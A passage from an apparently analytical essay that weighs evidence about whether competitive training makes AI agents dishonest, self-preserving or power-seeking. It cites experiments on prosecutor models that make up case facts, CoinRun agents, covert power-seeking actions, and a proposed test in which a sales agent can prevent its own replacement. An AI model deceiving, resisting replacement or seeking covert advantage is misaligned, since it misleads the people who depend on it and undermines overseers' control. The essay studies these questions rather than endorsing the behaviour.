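Some of the dishonesty may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutor models claims that the models had invented and asked whether each was a fact about the case. The models got worse at recognising inventions as training went on, and did worse when answering in the role of prosecutor. A model that fails to recognise its own invention as false isn't carrying out a plan to deceive, though it can still get an innocent person convicted.

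Behaviour that looks like self-preservation also needs careful interpretation. The CoinRun agent learned to avoid enemies and lava because an agent that died early got no reward. This doesn't show that it valued its life, especially since reaching the coin ended the game. A commercial agent may likewise learn to work around interruptions without caring about survival.

Chen and colleagues tested for power seeking, which is closer to the behaviour that people fear. They looked for harmful or covert actions that gave an AI an unnecessary advantage, and the agents found training methods that made such actions less common. But the model already behaved this way at the start of the experiment, so we can't tell from the results whether competition, ordinary training or human writing caused the behaviour.

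To find out whether competition produces a drive to survive, researchers would have to make survival conflict with success. They could train sales agents as El and Zou did, then give each one a chance to prevent its replacement by giving up a sale. An agent whose only goal was sales should let the replacement go ahead. If agents became more likely to protect themselves as the competition went on, and agents trained on randomly chosen messages didn't, Hendrycks would have much better evidence than any of these experiments provides.
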